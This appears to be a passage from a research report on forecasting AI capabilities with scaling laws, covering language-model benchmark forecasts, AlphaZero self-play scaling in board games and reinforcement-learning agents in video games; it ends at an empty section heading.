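One way to get more data is to use models that other people have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), collected 77 models from 21 families and their scores on eight standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so three weighted combinations of the scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first alone captured nearly 80%. The researchers then related these combinations to the error on a harder task with an S-shaped curve:

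error = h / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

S is the set of three combined scores, and h, β and α are constants fitted to the data. Model families differ in how much compute they need to reach a given S, but the curve relating S to task performance is the same for all of them.

They fitted the curve to the 47 weaker models and tested it on the 30 stronger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, they used an even weaker set of models because too many of the 47 were already near perfect. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) on four tasks that Wei's team had classed as emergent.

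| Task | Forecast from benchmark scores | Forecast from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 points | 11 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 6 points | 14 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 points | 25 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 points | 35 points |

The researchers also registered their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The curves predicted the new models' performance well. The method also worked for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Using results from weaker models, the researchers predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of agent tasks to within about 1.5 points. On another collection, the error for GPT-4 was about 6 points.

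With enough models on the chart, some famous jumps turn out to be steep but smooth curves. The warning comes late, though, because the model has to exist before its scores on easier tasks can be used to forecast its score on a hard one. Within a family of models, the combined scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, so a developer could try to extrapolate them first and forecast from those. But Ruan and colleagues say that their laws don't carry over directly to pretraining as ordinary scaling laws do. The method is more useful to an outsider who has just got access to a model and wants to know which expensive tests to run.

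Developers can make two-step forecasts before training starts. They predict the loss from compute, often the loss on the correct answers to a particular task, and then convert that loss into a score. Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark results this way. Hu and colleagues tested only the second step, using an S-shaped curve to convert the true average loss into a predicted accuracy. Over 66 tasks, the predictions were still off by 3.56 points on average. Most of the models were small and their scores did not vary much, so even a crude guess could come close. On MMLU, the curve's error was 3.6 points, while always guessing the average score of the models used for fitting gave an error of 3.9.

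Hu's team cut the average error to 1.99 points with a neural network that uses the probabilities of 256,000 separate tokens instead of their average. Two models with the same average loss can be good at different tokens. The network also needs scores from the first fifth of a model's training run, so it can't make a forecast before the run begins.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, a paper from May 2026, points out that earlier methods had not been tested on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

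 Small models score close to zero on such tasks, which leaves no trend to extend.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the models hints. A hint reveals part of the information needed for the answer, so researchers can turn one hard benchmark into a series of easier ones on which even small models score above zero. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, so they can estimate the score without hints. The paper tested this method on the Delphi models, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. From models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, it forecast the score of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Marin had predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's loss to within 0.2%, but the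 standard forecast of its maths score was only about half the actual score.

Across GSM8K and two harder tests, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. This is the best evidence so far that small models contain usable information about abilities they don't yet show, though someone still has to pick the benchmark and write the hints.

### What models with equal loss have in common

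Two models with the same loss may still differ in what they can do. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) plotted models' loss on one set of text against their loss on another, comparing models that differed in their pretraining data, their network design or their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Changing the tokenizer or the design made little difference, but changing the data shifted the curve a great deal, which means that models with the same loss on the first set of text could have quite different losses on the second.

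In their 2026 study of very small models, Lourie and colleagues assume that models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity, whatever their size, design or hyperparameters. They call this general pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence, and assuming it lets them compare designs by loss alone.

The condition about data is essential. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) trained two series of models with the same design on very different mixtures of text, and models with the same validation loss performed differently on various tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites 2023 work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially on other tasks. Loss is therefore a useful guide to the abilities of models that one developer trains with the same recipe, but a poor guide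 for comparing models from companies that train on different, mostly secret, data.

Even where the correspondence between loss and capabilities holds, it implies only that two models with equal loss will have the same capabilities. This gives warning when a developer finds a cheaper way to reach an existing model's loss, because people can examine the existing model to see which capabilities will soon cost less. But a frontier model reaches a loss that no earlier model on the same data has reached, so there is no earlier model to compare it with. Lourie's team acknowledge that capabilities can be hard to know in advance even when equal loss guarantees that two models share them.

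### Abilities nobody thought to test

All of these methods start from a list of tasks, but a language model accepts any text as input. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of competence can stay unknown, even to the developer after training, until someone happens to try the right input. Their example is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them unintended access to GPT-3's general abilities.

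Ganguli's team then asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using descriptions based on records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The models were not built for this task, and few people would have thought to test them on it. The team considered it an inappropriate use of language models, and chose it to illustrate how a harmful ability could develop unnoticed as models grow if no benchmark measures it.

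Testing models on more tasks helps. Wei and colleagues suggested watching the tasks that current models fail, and they counted dozens in BIG-Bench on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Developers can use such a list to decide where to look, but not to predict when the scores will rise. The list also can't include tasks that nobody has imagined, and developers can't fit a curve for those tasks, however smooth the underlying improvement may be.

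### What post-training changes

Pretraining loss describes a model that few people will use, because developers train it further before release to follow instructions, hold a conversation and, increasingly, reason. In 2023 this further training seemed to have little effect on test scores. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human feedback, and concluded that its exam abilities came mainly from pretraining.

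Some effects of later techniques are predictable. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, and in Wei's survey it began to help only at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict fairly accurately how much it would help stronger ones on GSM8K. They did not test methods that involve further training or much more computation when answering.

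In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied post-training on a much larger scale, with about 5,000 models from existing records and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. They estimated the score that the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the score of a typical model. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the models. They fitted each curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

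On four of the six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and general reasoning, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The curves still held for about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, with the main exceptions in maths.

A 2-point error can mean that 96% of new models are below the curve instead of the intended 98%. In that case, twice as many models as intended have beaten the curve, and the error doesn't show by how much. Over all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The main tests compared periods only a few months apart, and only at amounts of compute that both periods covered. They show that the best results for a given amount of compute can be stable for a while, but not what a model with ten times as much compute will do.

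Maths was different. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the period their data covers, the best models with 13 billion parameters went from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge, models of the same size went from 15% to 52%. Pretrained models were close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on maths and on following instructions.

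Part of the rise in maths scores may have come from training models of the same size on more or better text. A forecast of pretraining loss could partly reflect that change, but not new post-training methods. Someone who knew the loss of every 13-billion-parameter model in advance, and converted it into maths scores based on the models available at the start, would have badly underestimated the later models' scores.

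## Do board-game agents trained by self-play follow similar laws?

Board-game agents trained by self-play do follow similar laws, at least in small games. When agents learn simple board games by playing against copies of themselves, their strength rises as a power law in training compute. Researchers also don't face the difficult step of inferring ability from loss, because a rating calculated from game results already measures how well an agent does what its developers trained it to do.

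Nearly all the evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each legal move and a value that estimates the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search looks ahead through possible continuations, favouring moves with a high probability or value and moves it has rarely tried. AlphaZero then chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.

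Training starts from a network with random parameters, and repeats a loop:

1. The program plays both sides of a game, searching before every move.
2. When the game ends, it records the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce the quantity (z − v)² − Σ π ln p, plus a small penalty on large parameters.
4. The updated network plays the next games.

The first term in step 3 is the squared difference between the game's result and the network's estimate v. The second is a cross-entropy, like a language model's loss. Minimizing it moves the network's move probabilities p closer to π, the proportions in which the search tried the moves. The search looks further ahead than the network can alone, so its choices are usually better. Copying them improves the network, which in turn improves later searches.

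DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games for AlphaZero and another 64 to train its network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. The fully trained version then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It also beat Elmo, the leading shogi program, by 90 wins to 8. The AlphaZero paper plots the program's rating against training time but does not fit a scaling law to the results.

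### Small boards that predict larger ones

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, looked for a scaling law in Hex. Two players take turns claiming hexagonal cells on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. There are no draws. The rules are the same for any board size, so an experimenter can make the problem harder in even steps by enlarging the board.

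Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and recorded each board's compute frontier, meaning the best Elo rating that any model reached with a given amount of training compute. The frontier is flat at first, where agents play no better than chance. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase, until it levels off at perfect play. The slope is the same on every board, but the compute needed to reach perfect play rises sevenfold each time the board grows by one cell per side. The six increases from 3×3 to 9×9 therefore multiply that compute by 7^6, or about 118,000.

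The compute needed to leave the flat stretch also rises, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how fast. The text gives a fourfold increase per step, while the fitted coefficients imply about a twofold one. The text also gives 500 Elo as the amount by which the gap between random and perfect play widens per step, while the coefficients imply 270. Both discrepancies remain in the revised version of April 2021.

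The coefficients are more likely to be right, because they agree with the rest of the law. If the line climbs 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, then the gap between random and perfect play is 500 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of compute at the top of the climb to compute at the bottom. When compute increases by a factor of seven at the top and two at the bottom, the gap widens by 500 × log₁₀(7/2), or 272 Elo. With a factor of four at the bottom, it would widen by only 122 Elo, which matches neither published figure.

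On larger boards, agents need more compute before they improve at all, but the range of compute between first improvement and perfect play also widens, which is reassuring for anyone watching for progress. According to the coefficients, the ratio of the compute needed for perfect play to the compute needed for first improvement grows by a factor of about 3.5 with each step up in board size.

The flat stretch is still a problem for a forecaster with little compute, who would see no progress on a large board and could not tell whether progress was one doubling of compute away or ten. Jones addressed this by extrapolating across board sizes, and a law fitted to the small boards predicted the frontiers on the larger ones. The hints that made hard maths problems easier for small language models work on a similar principle. Hex makes this extrapolation unusually easy because its rules are the same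 at every board size. Few tasks outside games come in such a series, and there is no obvious equivalent of the 3×3 board for writing software or planning an attack.

Jones also found that training compute can replace compute used during play. An agent with ten times the training compute can reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search at each move. More search can also make up for less training, so the owner of a finished agent can make it stronger by letting it search for longer. In that case, a forecast that counts only training compute will be too low. But ratings in Jones's games eventually stop rising with more search, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*.

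### Why a straight line in Elo is a power law

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) showed that a linear rise in Elo rating with the logarithm of compute is a power law on a different scale, although it doesn't look like the scaling laws for loss.

Give each player a strength γ, related to the rating R by

γ = 10^(R/400)

Substituting this into the Elo formula turns player A's expected score against player B into

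γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

Fogelson's team compares this to a lottery. Each player holds its own number of tickets, γ, and a single draw decides the game. A player with three times as many tickets as the opponent wins three games in four.

Now suppose that the rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in compute, so that R = c·log₁₀C plus a constant. Then

γ ∝ 10^((c/400)·log₁₀C) = C^(c/400)

Strength is therefore a power law in compute with exponent α = c/400. If agent A has used r times as much training compute as agent B, A's expected score against B is 1/(1 + r^(−α)).

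For Hex, 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute gives an exponent of 1.25, and Neumann and Gros estimated roughly 1.3 from Jones's data. In their own experiments, the exponent was 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago. The last column of the table converts each exponent into the increase in compute that takes an agent from winning 10% of its games against a fixed opponent to winning 90%.

| | Exponent | Elo per tenfold compute | Score with twice the opponent's compute | Score with ten times | Compute to go from 10% to 90% |
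|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% | 3,000 times |
| Highest random number wins | 1 | 400 | 67% | 91% | 81 times |
| Hex | 1.25 | 500 | 70% | 95% | 34 times |

The middle row describes a toy model that Jones offered as a possible explanation. Each player draws random numbers, with more draws for more compute, and the highest number wins. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result. If one side makes n independent attempts at a task and the other makes m, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the n + m. The first side therefore wins with probability n/(n + m), so its strength is proportional to n. This gives exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the task, provided ties have zero probability.

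Their theorem is about compute spent on repeated attempts, so it can't explain a law for training, but it does provide a useful comparison. As training compute grew, playing strength in Hex rose slightly faster than it would have from repeated attempts alone. In Connect Four and Pentago, it rose much more slowly than that.

The last column of the table matters most for advance warning. Two abilities can both follow regular laws in Elo, yet one can go from rare to near-certain success with 34 times the compute while the other needs 3,000 times. The ability with the steeper law looks much more like an emergent ability when its win rate is plotted against compute.

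Win rates also become a poor measure of progress once a program wins almost every game. They can't exceed 100%, while strength in a game without draws can in principle keep growing until play is perfect. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion. Chess programs can keep improving for years without changing that result. Forecasting when a program will beat people requires finding the human level on the rating scale, and progress far beyond that level doesn't affect the forecast.

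### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros chose games that agents can learn with little compute but that differ from each other. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6×6 board and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement, aiming for five in a row. A player has at most 7 possible moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago.

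The agents were small neural networks, with hidden layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide, and each training run was repeated six times from different random starting points. Matches between the agents produced ratings for 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. When agents trained for a long time, their strength rose as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. The best strength achievable with a given amount of training compute also followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.55.

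Together, these two laws determine how network size should grow with compute. Along the frontier, strength is proportional to both N^0.88 and C^0.55, so the best number of parameters must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The sizes of the agents on the frontier followed this prediction closely. With a thousand times as much compute, the best network is about 75 times as large, an increase between those given by the two competing rules for language models.

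Elo ratings can mislead when all the players learn the same habits, because the ratings then reflect only how those players do against each other. Neumann and Gros checked for this with a program that plays Connect Four perfectly. They made weaker versions of it by adding randomness to its choices, and rated the AlphaZero agents only by their games against these versions. The exponent for network size was almost the same as before. Ratings stopped rising once agents came within about 10 Elo of the perfect player, which confirmed that the straight line ended because the agents had almost nothing left to learn.

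The scaling law held for playing strength but not for loss. Neumann and Gros generated Connect Four positions by playing random moves, labelled them using a perfect player, and tested fully trained agents on them. As networks grew, their error in predicting the game's result fell slightly and then rose again. Their loss on move choice fell but stayed far from the minimum, and the smaller agents did worse on it than a player that gives every legal move the same probability. Tracking these losses would have revealed little of the steady improvement in play.

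The choice of positions may partly explain this result. Random moves lead to positions that good players rarely reach, and an agent does not need to evaluate those well. When the same researchers later tested agents on positions from real training games, larger networks gave more accurate estimates. Similarly, a language model's loss on the wrong kind of text can be a poor guide to a particular ability. Even on sensible positions, the accuracy of AlphaZero's network only partly determines its strength, because the search can correct many of the network's mistakes.

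### Why would such laws arise?

One proposed explanation of scaling laws in language models starts from the fact that some things come up much more often than others. By Zipf's law, the nth most common word in a large body of text appears roughly 1/n as often as the most common one, so the tenth appears about a tenth as often.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the same idea to skills. They assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law, so that the kth quantum is the relevant one for a share of the text

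p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant.

Suppose that the loss on a piece of text is b before the network learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on everything they cover and b on the rest. Its average loss is

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to an integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n upwards, which is proportional to n^(−α). Therefore

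L − a ∝ n^(−α)

The loss above its floor falls as a power law in n, the number of quanta learned. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, so the loss follows a power law in N with exponent α. For data, suppose that a network learns a quantum only after a fixed number of examples that use it. The last quantum it learns from D examples is then the one for which D × p_n equals that number. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss follows a power law in D with exponent α/(α+1).

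In this model, a smooth loss can coexist with sudden new abilities because each quantum arrives in a jump but affects only a small share of the text, so the average over thousands of them is smooth. Michaud's team demonstrated this with an artificial task of 500 puzzles, whose frequencies they set to follow a power law. To solve a puzzle, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits of a binary string was odd or even. Networks up to a certain size failed at a given puzzle and larger ones solved it, while the average loss fell as a power law.

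Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In Pythia, a public family of language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a certain model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many quanta at once. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a smooth curve and a sudden drop can both count as support for it.

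If the model is right, a quantum that comes up a tenth as often in the training data takes ten times as much data to learn, so a forecaster who could measure how often a skill comes up could estimate when a network would learn it. The loss alone shows only how many quanta a network has learned, not which ones, and learning a rare but dangerous skill would barely change it. So far nobody has a reliable list of a language model's quanta, let alone their frequencies.

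Theorists have continued to develop the link with Zipf's law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives the scaling of loss from Zipf's law under broad assumptions, using laws for how vocabulary and information grow with text length. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to networks trained on the same text several times. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so the supply of distinct text limits how much a larger network can gain.

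### Testing the explanation in AlphaZero

Board games are a good test of this theory because researchers can count every position an agent meets. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) counted the positions in AlphaZero's training games. In Connect Four and Pentago, a position's frequency fell as a power law in its rank, with an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.

The cause is how games branch. It can't be human taste, since AlphaZero trains without human games. In a game with b possible moves at every turn, random players, and no two routes to the same position, there are b^t possible positions after t moves, and each appears in one game out of b^t. Positions from earlier turns are all more common, but there are far fewer of them, so each position after t moves has a frequency rank of roughly b^t. Frequency is then roughly proportional to 1/rank, as in Zipf's law.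 The curve of frequency against rank has a step for each turn in this idealised game, but the rules of real games smooth the steps out.

The agents also learned positions roughly in order of frequency, as the quantization model predicts. Their estimates were best for the most common positions and got steadily worse for rarer ones, even though the common positions are the hardest to judge by calculation. Common positions come early in the game, when nearly everything is still undecided, and a conventional solver needs far longer to evaluate them than it does for rare, late positions.

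Neumann and Gros then tested whether changing the frequencies would change the scaling law, by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly agents choose moves. At a low temperature, Connect Four agents keep repeating a few popular games, which changes the distribution of positions. The exponent relating strength to network size changed with it, even over a range of temperatures in which the agents' chance of playing a best move stayed constant. This is better evidence of a link than a correlation between the two laws, because the researchers changed one and observed a change in the other.

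The results only partly agree with the theory. It predicts a straight-line relationship between the two exponents, but the measured relationship was curved. It also predicts a step in the errors between learned and unlearned quanta, but the errors rose smoothly with rank. More fundamentally, the derivation requires frequencies that fall faster than 1/k, since otherwise their sum over an endless list would be infinite, and the measured exponents for positions are at or below 1. Neumann and Gros treat positions only as stand-ins for skills, because many positions call for the same knowledge. No theory yet derives Elo ratings from frequencies.

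### When larger networks play worse

The law for network size did not hold in checkers or in Oware, an African game in which players move and capture seeds on a board of twelve pits. In both games, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell, a case of inverse scaling. The largest networks played worse than much smaller ones, although a larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can.

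Oware agents trained with different hyperparameters reached higher ratings, so the cause was not a ceiling at perfect play. Neumann and Gros looked instead at the positions that occur in the games. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until few are left, so many different games end in the same few positions. Two kings on a checkers board, for instance, can be arranged in only 992 ways. Late positions are therefore among the most frequent ones, which doesn't happen in Connect Four or Pentago, where the board fills up. In Oware, more than 80% of the positions beyond about the 160th most common are from the end of the game.

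Larger Oware networks evaluated these late positions more accurately than smaller networks did, but early positions less accurately. The loss matters more than the gain, because a short search can find the right move when the board is nearly empty, while opening play depends on the network's evaluation. The largest network initially improved on early positions, but its errors then levelled off and rose again towards the end of training.

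Neumann and Gros suggest that the forgetting comes from how self-play works. As both sides improve, the likely result from an early position changes, so the network has to keep revising what it has learned. The result from a late position stays the same. A large network that has fitted thousands of late positions may get stuck in a state where it predicts those well but has forgotten the openings. Language models trained on a fixed collection of text do not have targets that change in this way.

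This mechanism is still a hypothesis. The evidence for it is weaker in checkers, where late positions take over more gradually, and deleting all the late positions from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware. In 2022 the same researchers suspected that the problem came from describing the Oware board to the network in whole numbers. They also saw large networks fail on a toy problem, and fixed that by letting a new network generate training games only after it beat the old one. An earlier DeepMind program included such a check, but AlphaZero did not.

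Whatever the cause, the small networks showed no sign of the reversal. Someone extrapolating from them would have predicted that the largest networks would be the strongest. A forecaster who looked only at the compute frontier would also have missed the failure, because the frontier includes only the best agent at each level of compute. In the 2022 experiments, the failed networks never appeared on Oware's frontier, which kept rising with an exponent of 0.37. Extrapolating the frontier is the right way to predict the best agent anyone might build, but a poor way to predict what a particular large run will produce.

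### Laws that came after the achievement

These laws were published too late to give advance warning of AlphaZero. Jones published the Hex results in April 2021, more than three years after DeepMind reported AlphaZero's victories over the best chess and shogi programs, and the work on Connect Four and Pentago followed in 2022.

A lack of computing power does not explain the delay, since Neumann and Gros first saw a clear trend in a toy problem that they ran on a four-core desktop computer. Researchers could have fitted similar laws soon after AlphaZero appeared, if they had thought to look, but not before, because there were no AlphaZero agents to measure.

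It is also unclear how well a law from a small game applies to chess or Go. Neumann and Gros found that AlphaZero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had networks far smaller than the best size under their rule. If the rule holds for those games, DeepMind could have got stronger play from the same training compute with networks up to 100 times as large. It may not hold, because the games are much bigger and DeepMind used a different type of network. Either way, a forecaster who relied on the rule would have been wrong about how DeepMind built the program, how well it used its compute, or both.

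The evidence that these laws can predict new results is also thinner than for language models. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticise two studies, one by Jones and one by Neumann and Gros, for not validating the predictions of their fitted laws. This seems a little harsh on Jones, who did use results on smaller boards to predict results on larger ones. But neither study has an equivalent of the forecast Marin registered for Delphi.

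Small games also have a perfect player to measure against, which chess and Go lack. It fixes the top of the rating scale, so researchers know how far an agent is from perfect play. Without one, a law fitted to a pool of self-trained agents gives only the differences between their ratings. To forecast when such agents would beat Stockfish, someone would have had to put both on the same scale by playing weak agents against weakened versions of Stockfish. That was feasible in 2017, but the forecast would have had to be made quickly, because AlphaZero started from random moves and surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training on DeepMind's hardware.

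## Do agents in video games and robotics follow similar laws?

Agents in video games and robotics can follow scaling laws, but often not for the score that people care about. AlphaZero agents get ratings from their games against each other. An agent that plays alone can't be rated this way, so researchers usually judge it by its return, the total reward it collects in one episode, such as one attempt at a game level. Return depends on how the game's designer awards points, and it doesn't necessarily rise smoothly as the agent improves.

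In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) points out that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The curve of return against compute is therefore uneven, and a formula fitted to one part of it would not accurately predict the next.

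### Measuring an agent by compute

Hilton and colleagues replaced return with intrinsic performance, the least compute needed to train a network of any size in the same family to the same return as the agent. Suppose the best choice of network averages 10 points after 10^15 FLOP of training and 20 points after 2 × 10^15. An agent that averages 20 points then has an intrinsic performance of 2 × 10^15 FLOP, even if it used ten times that in training. Going from 10 to 20 points doubles intrinsic performance because it takes twice the compute.

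On this scale the learning curves became regular. For a network with N parameters and E interactions (steps taken in the game), intrinsic performance I followed

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where the other symbols are positive constants. As in the laws for language models, one term reflects the limited size of the network and the other its limited experience. Training compute C is proportional to N × E. At the best split, moving a little compute from size to experience makes no difference, which requires

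α_N (N_c/N)^(α_N) = α_E (E_c/E)^(α_E)

N^(α_N) therefore grows in proportion to E^(α_E), and the best size grows as C^(α_E/(α_N + α_E)).

The team tested the formula on StarPilot and two other games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new game levels automatically, and on a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2. They also tested it on an artificial task in which the agent gets a point for each handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset that it labels correctly. The formula fitted all of them once the team left out the start of training. The best network size grew as compute raised to the power of 0.40 to 0.65 in Procgen, about 0.76 in Dota 2 and 0.66 to 0.80 for the digits. With a thousand times the compute, the best network becomes 16 to 89 times as large in Procgen and about 190 times as large in Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues don't trust the exact values, and don't rule out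 that careful measurement would give about 0.5 everywhere, as Hoffmann's team found for language models.

The amount of training differed much more than the exponents. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits to use compute efficiently. One plausible reason is the delay between an action and its reward. In the digit task, each label is rewarded immediately, but the researchers made the algorithm also credit earlier labels for each reward, over a horizon h of 1 to 256 steps. Those labels had nothing to do with the reward, so crediting them added noise to every update. The noise grows roughly linearly with h, and an agent needs proportionally more data to average it out. The number of interactions needed for 99% accuracy was close to a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h. A law measured on tasks with quick feedback is therefore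 of little use for predicting how much training a task with slow feedback will take, even if the exponents are the same.

### Why intrinsic performance cannot forecast a score

By definition, the best agent in the family that can be trained with 10^17 FLOP has an intrinsic performance of 10^17 FLOP. This is true of every game, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict the agent's score. Intrinsic performance can be converted back into points only if someone has already trained an agent that gets those points.

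The formula can still predict how quickly a larger network would reach a score that agents have already achieved. In the hard version of StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues estimated that an infinitely wide network would match their largest network's final score after about half as many interactions. They acknowledge that they can't extrapolate to scores no agent has reached without some other measure that scales smoothly. A developer can therefore use intrinsic performance to decide how large a network to train, but not to predict what it will be able to do.

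Some games have a measure that scales smoothly. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the agent either collects a coin or fails. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power law in intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 on the easy setting and 0.48 on the hard one. Going from 90% success to 99% cuts this ratio from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11. With these exponents, that takes about 400 times the compute on the easy setting and 150 times on the hard one. AlphaZero's playing strength follows the same kind of law, with an opponent in place of the game level. In Dota 2, the team used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. The agents' ratings also roughly followed a scaling law, except at the highest ratings, where the agents may have been nearing a ceiling.

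### Turning a solo game into a contest

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied Elo ratings to games that have no opponent. They used StarPilot and Craftax, an exploration and combat game that rewards the agent for achievements such as defeating enemies or entering a dungeon. They set aside 1,024 versions of each game and had every trained agent play all of them. They then compared the agents in pairs on each version, counting the higher return as a win and equal returns as a draw. They calculated Elo ratings from these results and set the rating of a player that acts at random to zero.

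The agents learned with A2C, an algorithm that trains a network both to choose actions and to estimate future return. The team first used low-compute runs to find how the best batch size (the amount of experience in each update) and learning rate change with compute. They then trained networks of several sizes with five amounts of compute, from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, repeating each run ten times. The best rating rose by 241 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and by 224 in Craftax, close to the 220 for AlphaZero in Connect Four and Pentago. The table compares the extended lines with later runs. A perfect forecast would give 50% in the last column.

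| Game | Training compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Expected score of an agent with the predicted rating against the actual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 | 55.8% |
| StarPilot | 10^19 FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 | 61.3% |
| Craftax | 10^18 FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 | 43.6% |
| Craftax | 10^19 FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 | 61.4% |

At ten times the largest compute budget used to fit them, the forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points of win rate, too high in one game and too low in the other. At a hundred times, both were about 11 points too high. The agents trained with 10^19 FLOP were only as strong as the law predicts for a little under half that compute. Delphi's error over a 300-fold extrapolation was equivalent to a factor of only 1.1 in compute. Still, the Elo forecasts were far better than assuming no progress beyond 10^17 FLOP, which would have been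 off by about 400 points in StarPilot and 370 in Craftax, instead of 80.

The Craftax scaling curve may bend between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, where the rating rose by 98 points instead of the predicted 224. At 10^19 the team trained only the network size predicted to be best, and another size might have done better. But at 10^18 the predicted size scored only 25 points below the best one, so this probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. The agent also still had room to improve, since it scored 54.0% on the Craftax benchmark. The previous published record was 20.6%, set by an agent trained on 4 billion frames rather than 135 billion.

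Forecasts based on return were much worse. In StarPilot, a straight line fitted the returns well up to 10^17 FLOP but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, a straight line did not fit even the small runs, and its error at 10^18 FLOP was very large. Elo avoids this problem because it depends only on which agent did better, not by how much. Squaring every return, for example, would not change the order of the agents, so their ratings would stay the same.

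The test was slightly easier than a real forecast. The league that produced the ratings included the agents trained with 10^18 FLOP, so the small agents' ratings rested partly on comparisons with agents whose ratings the law was supposed to predict. A developer making a forecast would not have those results yet. I doubt this changed the slopes much.

### What a rating leaves unsaid

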